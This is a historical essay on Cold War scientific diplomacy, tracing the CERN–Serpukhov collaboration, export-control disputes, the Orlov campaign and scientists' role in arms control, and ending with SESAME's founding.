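The Serpukhov collaboration was far larger than the exchange between CERN and Dubna, which involved a handful of visitors who needed little more than desks and visas. CERN built two major pieces of equipment for the Soviet national laboratory at Serpukhov and sent staff to install them. In return, CERN physicists could work at the most powerful accelerator in the world.

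The idea came up in the summer of 1964, when Victor Weisskopf, the Austrian-born theorist who then directed CERN, talked to Anatoly Logunov during a boat trip on the Volga at Dubna. Logunov had left Dubna the year before to become the first director of IHEP. His institute belonged to the Soviet State Committee for the Utilization of Atomic Energy, so the two physicists could not conclude an agreement themselves. Weisskopf wrote to the committee's chairman, Andronik Petrosyants, in June 1965 and sent a formal proposal in December, his last month in office. His successor, the French physicist Bernard Gregory, negotiated in Moscow in May 1966. Gregory and Petrosyants signed the agreement on 4 July 1967.

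### What each side offered

CERN undertook to design, build and start up a fast ejection system and a radiofrequency separator. Fast ejection sends the circulating protons out of the accelerator's ring in one short burst, towards an external target. Without an ejection system, physicists have to put a target inside the ring and use whatever particles fly out. Collisions in the external target produce mostly pions, along with rarer particles such as kaons and antiprotons.

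The separator picks out the rarer particles. Without one, most bubble-chamber photographs would have shown pions. Magnets first select particles of the same momentum. Among these, the heavier ones travel slightly more slowly and arrive later. Rapidly alternating fields in the separator's cavities push each particle sideways by an amount that depends on when it arrives. The pushes from successive cavities cancel out for the unwanted particles, which hit a metal block, while the others miss the block and carry on. CERN's separator was to deliver kaons at momenta up to 36 GeV/c.

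Soviet physicists had the larger accelerator but lacked such instruments. Roman Sulyaev, IHEP's vice-director, visited CERN in January 1965 and took a particular interest in its own separator, which had just come into use. CERN's largest accelerator reached only 28 GeV, and the United States was planning one of 200 GeV. Bryan Montague, who led the separator project, pointed out in November 1965 that CERN's physicists could use Serpukhov to reach the energy range of the first American experiments before the American machine started.

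In exchange for the equipment, joint teams from CERN, its member states and the Soviet Union could run experiments with electronic detectors and take bubble-chamber film home to analyse. A committee of six scientists from each side supervised the programme. The agreement was to last five years from the date CERN's equipment first worked satisfactorily, but joint work began at once. Hof and colleagues describe a seller's market in which the Soviet side got favourable terms and CERN made economic concessions it would not repeat in 1975.

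The accelerator set its record three months after the signing. According to CERN Courier's *Forty years of high-energy physics in Protvino* (2003), a CERN delegation under Gregory was at the institute in October 1967 when the beam passed a critical energy of 8 GeV. The visitors congratulated their hosts but thought reaching the design energy of 70 GeV would take much more time and work. The machine reached 76 GeV on the night of 14 October, two days after passing the critical energy.

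CERN's engineers took over four years to deliver their part. They sent the equipment to Protvino in stages in 1970 and 1971, mostly by road, and at one point about 100 people from CERN, including wives and children, were living there. The ejection system first delivered protons to an external target in February 1972, and the complete beam with its separators ran in May and June. By then Fermilab, the new American laboratory near Chicago, had reached 200 GeV, so the five-year term began just as Serpukhov lost the advantage that had attracted CERN. Lock still considered the work worthwhile because CERN used the experience to build its next accelerator.

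### Working on one experiment

European physicists had begun experiments well before that. Their detectors left CERN in July 1968, and Alan Wetherell's CERN group worked with Yuri Prokoshkin's Soviet group for about a year. Physics Today's *CERN‐Serpukhov Collaboration Yields Data on Particle Yields* (1969) called this the first time Western and Soviet scientists had worked together on one instrument, with each group supplying part of the apparatus.

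The teams first counted the particles that protons knocked out of targets inside the ring. They then measured total cross-sections, which express how likely two particles are to interact when they meet. The values levelled off above 30 GeV for most of the particles tested, but rose by a few per cent for positively charged kaons hitting protons. Physicists called this rise the "Serpukhov effect", and later measurements at CERN and Fermilab showed that cross-sections also rise for other particles of the same broad family.

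This joint publication is better evidence of trust between scientists than anything from the early visits to Dubna. A faulty detector could easily have produced a rise of a few per cent, so each group risked its reputation on apparatus that the other had built, though its members could inspect it and repeat the measurement.

The order of delivery also required some trust. The Soviet side gave CERN beam time more than three years before it received a working ejection system in return. Once the equipment was at Protvino, CERN could not easily remove it and depended on its hosts to honour the agreement. But each side always had something more to gain from the other, so self-interest could have sustained the arrangement even if there was little trust.

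The exchange of people was far larger than at Dubna. From 1968 to 1975, about 50 Soviet scientists a year came to CERN, and about 90 a year went to the Soviet Union from CERN and its member states.

### Getting the equipment past export controls

The United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on trade with communist countries through CoCom, a committee based at a secret address in Paris. Its lists covered much more than weapons. According to *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a history of British export controls, the version Britain published in 1966 filled fifteen pages of fine print and had more than 240 subcategories of industrial goods. The United States also claimed a say over American parts in other countries' products.

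The British list warned manufacturers, in bold type, not to reveal technical know-how to the countries concerned, and described visiting technicians and trainees as "a particular danger". The Serpukhov agreement depended on such visits. Soviet engineers took part in the work at CERN, and Gregory argued in January 1970 that they had to be there to learn to operate the equipment. As a member of CERN, Britain was helping to pay for a kind of training that it warned its own companies against.

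CERN could do this partly because it was in Switzerland, where officials interpreted the rules generously. In 1948 they had interpreted a ban on re-exporting American goods as covering only unprocessed goods. CERN only had to declare what it was sending. When it wanted to ship equipment to Dubna in 1970, it argued that most of the equipment's value came from its own assembly and development work, and very little from the foreign parts. The representative of the Swiss machine industry who handled the request replied that a licence "should be readily available".

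In the early summer of 1968 CERN gave the Swiss foreign ministry a list of the equipment in its first large consignment for Serpukhov, sorted by origin. Switzerland could by itself clear anything made by Swiss firms or at CERN, but parts from other countries needed permission from the country of origin. The French and West German governments had replied by 10 June, and Hof and colleagues found no sign of objections from them or from the Swiss. A list from April 1969 contains 22 commercially made components from France, Sweden, West Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. The European governments also approved the components from their own countries.

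The United States refused to license a laser and some similar equipment. Correspondence about the problem had begun by October 1967, and in May 1968 Lock told Gregory that IHEP would solve it by providing all the equipment for the second part of the experiment. The refusal probably kept little from the Soviet Union, where two physicists had shared the 1964 Nobel Prize for the research behind the laser.

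CERN and IHEP at first kept quiet about these shipments. They changed their minds when they saw that the pictures made good publicity, and CERN's magazine regularly showed crates, lorries and a giant Antonov cargo plane at Geneva airport. European governments had evidently decided that physics equipment posed little risk. Western Europe had been pressing for looser trade controls for years, so their permission does not show that they trusted the Soviet Union more than before.

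### The quarrel over British computers

Most of what CERN sent was of little use outside a physics laboratory, but a computer that reconstructs particle tracks from photographs can also do calculations for weapons. IHEP needed a great deal of computing. Its French bubble chamber, Mirabelle, eventually took more than three million pictures. The institute ordered two 1906A computers from International Computers Limited (ICL), a company formed in 1968 from nearly all of Britain's computer makers.

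In 1970 the United States vetoed the sale because the computers contained American components. The Conservative prime minister, Edward Heath, raised the veto with President Nixon that December and followed up with an urgent message. He reminded Nixon of a remark at Camp David that such a sale "meant much more to the smaller British economy" than to the American one. Nixon replied favourably two months later, and officials then negotiated the details. On 2 July 1971 Heath told Parliament that the United States had withdrawn its objection to the sale, worth over £5 million, and that the contract would ensure that the computers were used only for peaceful purposes (Hansard, 1971). *Swimming with the coelacanth* records another condition, that Britain support continued "tight controls" on computers when CoCom next reviewed its lists.

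The British suspected that American controls also protected American companies. In 1969 ICL's chairman had warned the government that IBM must get "no inkling" of the state of negotiations over another Soviet order, and Harold Wilson, then prime minister, had agreed to conceal the scale of ICL's hopes from Washington. The suspicion had some basis. The CIA's *Inquiry from Mr. George Murphy, Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1971), a file about ICL's sales to communist countries, includes a February 1970 report from The Times that the Serpukhov computers were still waiting for licences while, according to unconfirmed reports, the American firm Burroughs had sold five large machines to the Soviet Union.

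In *Investigating CERN's Science Diplomacy in the Midst of the Cold War*, Grigoris Panoutsopoulos, one of Hof's co-authors, treats the ICL computers as diplomatic assets and describes serious friction between Britain and the United States that involved the CIA and CoCom. Most of the diplomacy over the licence took place between the two allies. In March 1971 the Labour MP Tam Dalyell asked Heath whether Nixon wanted on-site inspections and limits on how the computers operated. Heath would not disclose the discussions. When Dalyell asked whether he would take up the sale with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, Heath said he had no plans to do so, according to Hansard.

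If Washington did ask for inspections, it wanted them as a substitute for trust. Heath's appeal was based on the needs of British industry and does not suggest that a decade of contact between physicists had made the Soviet Union a safer customer. American policy relaxed later. In March 1974 a U.S. State Department decision memorandum, *U.S. Policy on the Export of Computers to Communist Countries*, raised the processing-speed limit for a simplified export procedure from 8 to 32 million bits per second. By then Nixon had held two summits with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

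### Czechoslovakia and Helsinki

Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August 1968, about a month after the first detectors had left CERN. Some people questioned whether exchanges with the Soviet Union should continue, but the experiment went ahead. In September, with the troops still in Prague, physicists from both blocs met at Semmering in Austria for the second of the small seminars on future accelerators that had begun in Riga. Twenty-six attended, fewer than the year before, and Lock does not explain why. In April 1969 Léon van Hove, CERN's leading theorist, told an American colleague that the Europeans were satisfied with the collaboration.

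The invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the first American–Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons until November 1969, but the physicists kept working together, which counts in the laboratories' favour. However, neither Lock nor Hof and colleagues mention any official who used the connection to discuss the invasion or restart the arms talks. The collaboration may have continued partly because the equipment was already in Serpukhov, and CERN would have lost the use of it by withdrawing.

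In 1974 CERN's managers watched politics more closely. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which had opened in Helsinki the year before, was negotiating principles for relations between the two blocs. An internal CERN report said the outcome would affect how far scientific work with the East could go, and the managers put off decisions on renewing the agreement. Lock gives a more technical reason for the long preparation. CERN wanted to open its own accelerators to Soviet teams, and it became clear during 1974 that this would require a new agreement with the State Committee. Both reasons could have applied, but the internal report is direct evidence that CERN expected governments to set the limits of cooperation.

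CERN and the State Committee signed the new protocol on 10 July 1975, three weeks before 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act. Willibald Jentschke, who had succeeded Gregory, said at the signing that cooperation was like vodka, a taste that "once acquired, becomes a habit". The protocol extended the joint programme to CERN's installations, including the Super Proton Synchrotron, then under construction. CERN now had the more attractive machine and could set stricter terms. Its managers wanted money and equipment from the Soviet side, and the protocol provided for only one joint experiment with electronic detectors at CERN at a time.

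### Rivals for Soviet partners

Hof and colleagues argue that competition produced much of this cooperation, and that the most important rivalry was often between Western Europe and the United States.

France reached an agreement with the Soviet Union before CERN did. President Charles de Gaulle, who had quarrelled with the United States over NATO and Vietnam, wanted a foreign policy independent of Washington and closer relations with Moscow. Washington imposed stricter visa rules on French physicists, and Weisskopf complained in 1965 of a "little cold war between France and the USA" that was damaging science. In June 1966 de Gaulle concluded a declaration with the Soviet head of state, Nikolai Podgorny, on cooperation in foreign affairs, science and technology. It led to an agreement that gave French physicists access to Serpukhov in return for Mirabelle, and more than a hundred researchers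 and family members later moved into a "French village" at Protvino. French delegates to CERN's council, especially Francis Perrin, the head of France's atomic energy commission, then pressed CERN to follow.

American physicists had been interested just as early. Maurice Goldhaber, who directed Brookhaven National Laboratory, spoke to Logunov at the same 1964 conference as Weisskopf did. In 1966 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a joint experiment at Serpukhov, but by then the Soviet side was getting what it wanted from Europe and lost interest. Seaborg tried again in 1967 with terms much like CERN's, but the talks stalled in May 1968. Hof and colleagues could not establish why, though the invasion of Czechoslovakia cannot have been the cause because it came three months later.

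The first American group finally arrived in 1970. Arthur Liberman, then a young physicist at the University of California, Los Angeles, was one of six scientists who spent six months at Protvino, most of them with their families. The team on the Soviet side included Russians, Uzbeks, Poles and a Romanian. *Cold War particle-physics collaborations* (Liberman, 2020) describes "forming friendships" during the long winter. Some participants later met again at Fermilab to repeat the experiment.

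On 30 November 1970 the American and Soviet governments signed an agreement between Fermilab and Serpukhov. Like CERN's agreement with Serpukhov, it ran for five years, but it balanced the two sides' contributions much more strictly. Each side would supply equipment and send seven scientists to the other's laboratory, and they would publish their results in joint reports. Such matching could protect two governments that did not trust each other, but it had already held back their earlier exchanges.

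Hof and colleagues use the term "American jealousy" for Washington's fear of losing its lead and being left out. Their best evidence is that in May 1970 Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, proposed an American–Soviet study group on the next generation of accelerators. Handler left out the Europeans, partly because he was annoyed that they had been meeting Soviet physicists every year without Americans. This grievance was already out of date if Lock is right that American scientists attended the third of those meetings, in Tbilisi in September 1969, but Hof and colleagues date the first American invitation to two years later.

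In June 1971 Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, rejected an American plan for an exclusively bilateral group. Few Western physicists had done more than Weisskopf for cooperation with the Soviet Union, but he did not know the plan was American, and a month later he complained to Seaborg about "Russian insistence on bilateral action".

The competition thesis explains why so many people wanted agreements with Serpukhov at the same time, but it fits some of them better than others. Physicists also wanted data they could not get elsewhere, and they did not always keep secrets from their rivals. In April 1967 Gregory told Wolfgang Panofsky, director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, about CERN's negotiations, and Panofsky suggested that they keep each other informed but proceed separately. If, as the thesis holds, Europeans worked with the Soviet Union partly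 to gain on the Americans, and the Americans did so partly to catch up, the growth of these exchanges is a poor measure of trust between East and West.

### The accelerator nobody built

From the late 1950s some physicists wanted to build a single "world accelerator". Robert Wilson, later the first director of Fermilab, took up the idea in 1960. A CERN colleague who visited the United States noted that "the main breakthrough required is political" rather than financial.

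The plan came closest to official support during détente. Forty-five physicists, in equal numbers from the United States, the Soviet Union and Europe, met at Morges, near Lausanne, in September 1971. They decided to form the study group that Handler had proposed, but with European members. In 1973 Nixon and Brezhnev signed an agreement that mentioned joint design and construction of facilities. The next year Wilson proposed merging IHEP, CERN and Fermilab into a World Physics Institute with three branches under a "super-council".

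None of this led to a shared machine. Hof and colleagues blame the difference in aims between physicists, who wanted higher energies, and governments, which wanted national advantage. The United States later pursued its own giant accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, but never finished it.

The failure of the plan for a single world accelerator is better evidence about trust between governments than the success of the exchanges. Under the Serpukhov agreement, each side kept its own laboratories and risked some equipment and a few years' work. With a single world accelerator, physicists in every bloc would have run the risk that Boris Vannikov had seen in CERN in 1955, that a hostile host or partner could close the machine to them. Neither Moscow nor Washington had come to accept that risk twenty years later, despite the cooperation in between.

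### Which came first

If the laboratories had improved political relations, at least some of their agreements should have come before the corresponding thaw. The main dates are these:

| Laboratory agreement or step | Nearest political steps | Order |
|---|---|---|
| CERN and IHEP begin talks, summer 1964 | Partial nuclear test ban and Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | Politics first |
| France gains access to Serpukhov, 1966 | Franco-Soviet declaration, June 1966 | Part of the same policy |
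| CERN and IHEP sign, July 1967 | Franco-Soviet declaration, June 1966; strategic arms talks open, November 1969 | After the French thaw, before the superpowers' |
| Americans work at Serpukhov and the Fermilab agreement follows, 1970 | Strategic arms talks open, November 1969; Moscow summit, May 1972 | After the talks opened, before the summit |
| CERN and the State Committee sign the protocol, July 1975 | Helsinki conference opens, July 1973; Final Act, August 1975 | During the talks, after CERN had waited for them |

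Liberman saw his stay as being in the spirit of détente "a full two years" before Nixon met Brezhnev in Moscow. The summit did come two years later, but the arms talks were already under way during his stay, and both governments had to approve his visit. The CERN agreement of 1967 is a stronger case because it preceded the main thaw between the superpowers, although the United States was not a party to it.

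West Germany may offer the best example of scientific cooperation preceding political agreement. It belonged to CERN and approved exports to Serpukhov in 1968 and 1969, before signing a treaty with Moscow in August 1970 that renounced force and accepted Europe's existing borders. This sequence does not establish that the cooperation influenced the treaty. Bonn had begun to soften its eastern policy in late 1966, and Hof and colleagues cite no document in which a German official gave the physicists' work as a reason for the treaty.

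Several participants nevertheless believed that the work had political value. At the inauguration of CERN's equipment on 8 June 1972, Jentschke said that scientists had progressed from attending conferences together to working in the same laboratory, where they could better understand each other's methods. Petrosyants compared the collaboration with Nixon's visit to Moscow, which had ended nine days earlier. His comparison is consistent with the Soviet government valuing the ceremony as a display of a policy it had already adopted. CERN Courier's *The seeds of East-West collaboration* (1999) made a larger claim, that the 1967 agreement "opened the door to wider East–West collaboration in general". This is fair for particle physics, though Dubna and the French had already begun some of that collaboration. In politics, at least for France, cooperation with the East came before the agreement.

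Gilberto Bernardini, an Italian member of CERN's scientific policy committee, was more candid in November 1967, when he called the project "of a political rather than scientific nature". He hoped that it would improve international relations, but he expected that it would be hard to persuade his government to invest a large sum if the return in physics was doubtful.

Yves Goldschmidt-Clermont, the Belgian physicist who ran the exchange for CERN, was at first refused entry to the United States in 1950 because officials thought he might have communist connections. By 1973, when Serpukhov was no longer the leading accelerator, he considered the diplomatic and institutional side of the exchange at least as valuable as the science. CERN kept the exchange going even when its physicists had less to gain from Soviet machines, which suggests that this belief influenced its decisions. But Goldschmidt-Clermont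 also worried about CERN's own position. After the Nixon–Brezhnev agreement of 1973, he wrote that the laboratory was eager to keep its role in East–West collaboration, at a time when the superpowers could increasingly deal with each other directly.

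## Dissidents, Afghanistan and arms talks: the exchanges from 1977 to 1991

CERN waited for the Helsinki talks before it renewed its Soviet agreement in 1975. The Soviet government signed the Helsinki Final Act, which included promises on human rights, and in 1976 the accelerator physicist Yuri Orlov founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to press the authorities to keep them. The KGB arrested him in February 1977.

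Orlov had called for democracy in a speech in 1956, after which Moscow's Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics (ITEP) dismissed him and the authorities barred him from research in the capital. He moved to Armenia and designed an electron accelerator there, according to CERN's *Yuri Orlov*, an obituary by people who had campaigned for him. In 1973 he returned to Moscow and joined the dissidents around Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb. The National Security Archive's *Remembering Professor Yuri Orlov* (2020) credits him with proposing glasnost, or openness, almost fifteen years before Mikhail Gorbachev did.

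In May 1978 a court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five of internal exile, after a trial closed to the public and the press. Several physicists at CERN had met him, and a group of staff founded the Yuri Orlov Committee. The founders included Georges Charpak, a detector specialist who later won the Nobel Prize. The committee sought support from political leaders in CERN's member states, and staff questioned whether exchanges with the Soviet Union should continue.

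The committee's work is good evidence of loyalty between scientists, because its members risked a collaboration that CERN valued for the sake of a colleague. But that loyalty also caused friction with the government that ran their partner institutes. This went beyond the earlier worry at Dubna and Serpukhov, which was that trust between physicists would not spread to governments.

The Soviet government did not fully trust its own travelling scientists. In 1976 Sergei Polikanov, a nuclear physicist at Dubna, was planning an experiment at CERN and asked to bring his family. Officials refused, and the next year he told Western correspondents about the refusal, as Physics Today reported in 1979. A family at home gave a physicist a strong reason to return, and Soviet officials apparently still wanted that security sixteen years after the first visits between Dubna and CERN.

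### What CERN allowed its staff to say

CERN's managers had long restricted political campaigns at the laboratory. *The Protest that Never Was* (Hof, Ienna and Turchetti, 2024) traces these restrictions through CERN's archive. Staff regulations of 1955 required the director-general's approval for any political activity. In 1964, 900 CERN workers signed a petition supporting a United Nations resolution on the release of political prisoners in South Africa. Victor Weisskopf, who was then starting the talks with Serpukhov, and his director of administration, George Hampton, forbade the organiser to publicise the petition. Weisskopf wrote that CERN "must remain neutral".

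From 1968 staff only had to inform the director-general of most political activities, but managers kept a good deal of control. In 1972 about 1,200 people at CERN signed an appeal, written by Charpak and two others, asking their governments to intervene against the American bombing of Vietnam. The Committee of Council, where member states' delegates prepare the council's decisions, blocked its publication, and the governments never received it.

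Hof, Ienna and Turchetti argue that the managers were protecting CERN's relations with its Swiss hosts, its member governments and its partners in both superpowers. The managers also restrained campaigns about South Africa and Vietnam, which supports this argument because they would have had no reason to do so if they had only wanted to please Moscow.

Orlov's supporters had more freedom than the earlier campaigners. They formed a committee under his name, and the Staff Association's journal covered its activities. The member states' delegates were more guarded. In June 1978, a month after Orlov was sentenced, and again in 1981, the Committee of Council considered whether human rights in the Soviet Union should affect the exchange. Both times it kept the question off the council's agenda and decided that delegates should discuss it only outside official meetings.

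By 1982 the Orlov campaign had put the exchange programmes at serious risk. That December the Committee of Council still recommended continuing them, to gain access to a much larger accelerator planned at Serpukhov. The council approved the extension in June 1983, but the Soviet Union never finished the accelerator.

The exchange even grew, taking in five more Soviet institutes from 1983, according to Hof and colleagues. They included ITEP, which had dismissed Orlov in 1956, and the Novosibirsk institute where he had earned his second doctorate. Orlov was then still in the labour camp. Shortly before the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the two sides agreed to expand their work again, which later formed a basis for Russia's part in the Large Hadron Collider.

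This record suggests that cooperation gave CERN's governing bodies a reason to keep quiet. They wanted something from the Soviet side and could have lost it by holding an official debate about Orlov. Delegates or managers may have pleaded for him in private, but Hof, Ienna and Turchetti report no such appeal. The campaigners saw the exchange as leverage because the Soviet Union also wanted it. But CERN could use that leverage only if it was prepared to stop the exchange, and the council decided to extend it.

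### American scientists cancel their visits

Western physicists had begun to protest soon after Orlov's arrest. In March 1977, 220 of them in Europe and the United States sent a telegram of concern to the vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, according to Hsia's *Professors Protest Dissident's Arrest*. After Orlov was sentenced, many Americans refused to travel.

On 22 May 1978 the American side of a joint committee on the fundamental properties of matter notified its Soviet counterpart that a group of physicists was postponing its visits. Six of them, from Yale, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and four national laboratories, explained the decision in a letter to the directors of eight Soviet nuclear research centres (Bromley, Feshbach and colleagues, 1978). Physics Today (1978) printed the letter, titled *Soviet boycott by US physicists over Orlov*, as representative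 of several groups that had cancelled or postponed visits.

Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Harvard physicist, told The Harvard Crimson that the Soviet Academy had met more than a year of protests with "complete silence", and that the cancellations were a signal that it should not take the exchanges for granted. In July 1978 a Soviet court sentenced another member of the Helsinki Group, the computer specialist Anatoly Shcharansky, to thirteen years for alleged spying. Through an American campaign called Scientists for Orlov and Shcharansky, thousands of scientists pledged to restrict cooperation with the Soviet Union until it released the men. The campaign later added Sakharov's name to its title.

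Some doubted that a long boycott was wise. A scientist named Abrahams told Physics Today in 1979 that physicists had to balance "the value of scientific contact" against what protest could achieve. A boycott punished Soviet colleagues who had no say in the trials and kept away some visitors who might have brought news of prisoners.

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and President Jimmy Carter responded by deferring most new exchanges. In January 1980 the Soviet government banished Sakharov, who had criticised the invasion, to the closed city of Gorky. Twenty-nine Harvard physicists and 56 from MIT warned the Soviet Academy that this would "inevitably lead to a serious deterioration" in scientific exchange. The Harvard Crimson reported that the deterioration had already begun. The US National Academy of Sciences then suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy for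 six months. In 1982, after Poland's government declared martial law, the Reagan administration let the main American–Soviet agreement on science and technology lapse. CERN's member states recommended continuing their own cooperation that same year.

Herwig Schopper later wrote with approval that CERN had kept to its principles through the Afghan crisis. The laboratory did keep working, as it had after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, but this was partly because of how it was set up. Carter could defer American exchanges by himself, whereas stopping CERN's programme required a decision by twelve member states, some of them neutral, which had no common foreign policy.

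### How Orlov was freed

Comparing American and European policy gives a rough test of whether scientists have more influence when they break off contact or when they keep it. On the available evidence, neither approach worked quickly. The Soviet government banished Sakharov after more than a year of boycotts. CERN's exchange ran during most of Orlov's seven-year sentence, but he served the full term under extreme conditions, and the authorities then sent him to Siberia.

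Yuri Orlov left the Soviet Union in October 1986. A Central Committee document of 30 September had proposed expelling him, although his internal exile ran until February 1989. The Bukovsky Archive's *Deportation or the Madhouse* reproduces part of the document. His release was part of a wider deal between Washington and Moscow over Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist whom the KGB had arrested, and a Soviet employee of the United Nations whom the Americans had charged with spying. Shcharansky had left in a prisoner exchange that February, and in December Gorbachev allowed Sakharov to return to Moscow.

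The former members of the Orlov Committee credit "continuing international pressure". They had an interest in thinking so, but they may be partly right. The pressure included both boycotts and the campaign at CERN, and American officials could ask for Orlov by name because scientists had made him well known. But the timing points to Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and wanted better relations with the West. All three men were free within two years, though years of boycotts and exchanges had not moved his predecessors.

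In 1988 Orlov, by then at Cornell University, came to CERN for a sabbatical. He worked in the accelerator division on "shaking", a technique for clearing stray ions from a beam.

### The dinner for the arms negotiators

The most ambitious claim for CERN in this period is Schopper's story that a dinner helped American and Soviet disarmament negotiators. He has published two versions, which do not quite match.

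Schopper's two accounts of the dinner differ. In his 2022 article, an unnamed negotiator asked for his help in 1985, the guests were "the key experts", and the dinner resolved the deadlock. *Herwig Schopper* (Schopper and Gillies, 2024), a biography based on long interviews, says the talks had stalled after the Reagan–Gorbachev summit of November 1985. According to the biography, the request came from "the head of the US delegation, Alvin Trivelpiece", a physicist Schopper knew, the guests were the heads of the two delegations, and the dinner only "seemed to get things moving in the right direction".

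There were arms talks in Geneva that could have stalled. The Soviet Union had broken off negotiations at the end of 1983, and they resumed when Gorbachev took office, according to Swissinfo. Trivelpiece, who ran the research office of the US Department of Energy, did not lead the American delegation. Its head was Max Kampelman, a lawyer, whose negotiations led to the treaties of 1987 and 1991 on nuclear missiles, according to ADST, an American archive of interviews with diplomats.

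Trivelpiece's office was responsible for fusion research, and at the November summit Reagan and Gorbachev also backed a joint project on nuclear fusion, which grew into the reactor project ITER. Schopper may have hosted a dinner about fusion, or about some technical part of the wider talks, and remembered it decades later as a dinner about disarmament. This is a guess, but it would explain the American guest's presence better than the published story does.

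It is also hard to tell what a dinner in late 1985 or early 1986 achieved, since no known step in the talks corresponds to it. Reagan and Gorbachev's next summit, at Reykjavik in October 1986, ended without an agreement. They signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, after Gorbachev had dropped his demand to link it to limits on American missile defence.

Neither version names a Soviet guest, gives an exact date or cites a document. James Gillies, Schopper's co-author, writes that many of the stories in the book took "considerable detective work" to verify, and the two men do not claim "absolute historical certainty" for all of them. The claim rests on one participant's memory, which is wrong about at least one important detail. His account is reasonable evidence that a dinner took place, but not proof that CERN influenced arms control.

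Negotiators in Geneva sometimes wanted to get away from the formal table. Time's *As anxious Europe watches* describes Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky opening missile talks in 1981 across a four-foot-wide teak table. The following July they went for a walk in the Jura mountains, not far from CERN, and worked out a compromise sitting on a log. The episode makes Schopper's story more plausible, because it shows that private talks could produce ideas that official sessions had not. But the two men did not need a laboratory to reach their compromise, and it failed because Washington and Moscow both rejected it.

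### Scientists who advised on the weapons

Other scientists did influence arms control, and the evidence for how they did it is much better. Many of them met through the Pugwash conferences. Since 1957, these had brought together scientists from both blocs, including weapons designers and government advisers, to discuss nuclear arms in private. CERN never hosted one, although Hof, Ienna and Turchetti found that Geneva's local Pugwash group met at the laboratory.

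Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who took part in later talks of this kind, described one case in Physics Today in 1989. In 1964 American scientists told Soviet colleagues that defences against ballistic missiles would not stop a determined attacker and would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overcome the other's defences. The Americans proposed a treaty to limit such defences. Two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade their government of this view, which contributed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

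The treaty also had other causes, including the cost of missile defence, and was signed eight years after the conversations. But the route from the conversations to the treaty is clear. The scientists exchanged an argument about the disputed weapons, and some of those who accepted it could repeat it to their leaders. Murray Gell-Mann was one of the Americans who presented it, at a Pugwash meeting in India. His closeness to government had made him useful in arms control, but it also made him unwelcome to many European physicists. In 1972 CERN twice postponed his lectures because its managers feared protests over his advice to the US military on Vietnam.

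Evgeny Velikhov was the central figure on the Soviet side in the 1980s. He directed the Soviet magnetic fusion programme, which worked with Western laboratories, and he often visited Princeton. He wore a Princeton tie when he first welcomed von Hippel to Moscow, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*. Von Hippel (2013) recalls that the Americans who talked to Velikhov about disarmament in 1983 and 1984 did not know he was in Gorbachev's circle of advisers.

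Velikhov's career is probably the best evidence in this period for the political value of civilian science. He met Western scientists through fusion research and drew on those contacts when he turned to arms control. Roald Sagdeev, who opened the Soviet space programme to foreign partners, followed a similar path. A shared laboratory might produce people like them. But their foreign contacts mattered because a Soviet leader was already listening to the two men, and most physicists who visited CERN or Serpukhov had no such access.

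In 1986 Velikhov helped the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The Reagan administration opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests, partly on the grounds that the Soviet Union could cheat. An underground explosion pushes outward in all directions, while most earthquakes come from blocks of rock sliding past each other, so the two produce different patterns of waves. The difference is hard to detect for small events from thousands of kilometres away. Detectors close to the site can pick up weaker signals, which makes cheating harder.

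The Soviet Union had suspended its tests, so the project recorded none at first. The project still showed that the Soviet government would allow American instruments near its test site, which many in Washington had doubted. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's sites, and in 1990 they brought into force two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of tests. A treaty banning all tests followed in 1996 but has never entered into force.

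Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran took part in the events they describe in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026), so they are hardly neutral judges of their own importance. But they come from both sides, and their account of Kazakhstan does not depend on memory alone, since photographs show Velikhov there with Thomas Cochran, who ran the project for the American group.

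The Kazakhstan project directly addressed a dispute between the governments. American officials doubted that they could verify a test ban, and the project's detectors produced evidence on whether they could. The kaon research at Serpukhov could not have provided such evidence. CERN was safe to share because its research was far removed from weapons, but for the same reason its physicists had little technical advice to offer arms negotiators.

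## How SESAME was founded and paid for, 1995 to 2017

SESAME's founders wanted governments that were still in conflict, some of which did not recognise each other, to own a laboratory together. CERN's members had stopped fighting each other by the time it was founded, and Dubna's founders were allies. Eliezer Rabinovici, a theoretical physicist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and one of SESAME's founders, writes in *From dreams to beams* (2023) that SESAME took roughly 25 years to set up, while CERN, which came after a war with a clear winner, took less than ten.

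### An opening after Oslo

Abdus Salam, a Pakistani Nobel laureate in physics, proposed a synchrotron for the region in the 1980s as part of a new university in Saudi Arabia, but nobody built it. Soon after Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed the first Oslo accord in September 1993, the Italian physicist Sergio Fubini stopped Rabinovici in a corridor at CERN and told him it was time to test his "idealism" about Arab–Israeli science. They formed a committee with colleagues, including Salam, and went to Cairo. Egypt had been at peace with Israel since 1979, and officials there told them that President Hosni Mubarak had decided to keep politics out of scientific cooperation with Israel.

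About 100 scientists met in a Bedouin tent at Dahab, on Egypt's Red Sea coast, from 19 to 26 November 1995. An Israeli extremist had murdered Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin two weeks earlier, and everyone stood in silence for him at the request of Egypt's minister for higher education, Venice Gouda. *SESAME* (Lausi, Gillies and Heuer, 2025), a portrait of the laboratory by people who have worked for or with it, reports that Egyptian and Israeli officials publicly supported scientific cooperation at the meeting. But relations between the governments soon worsened, and the committee moved its meetings to Turin.

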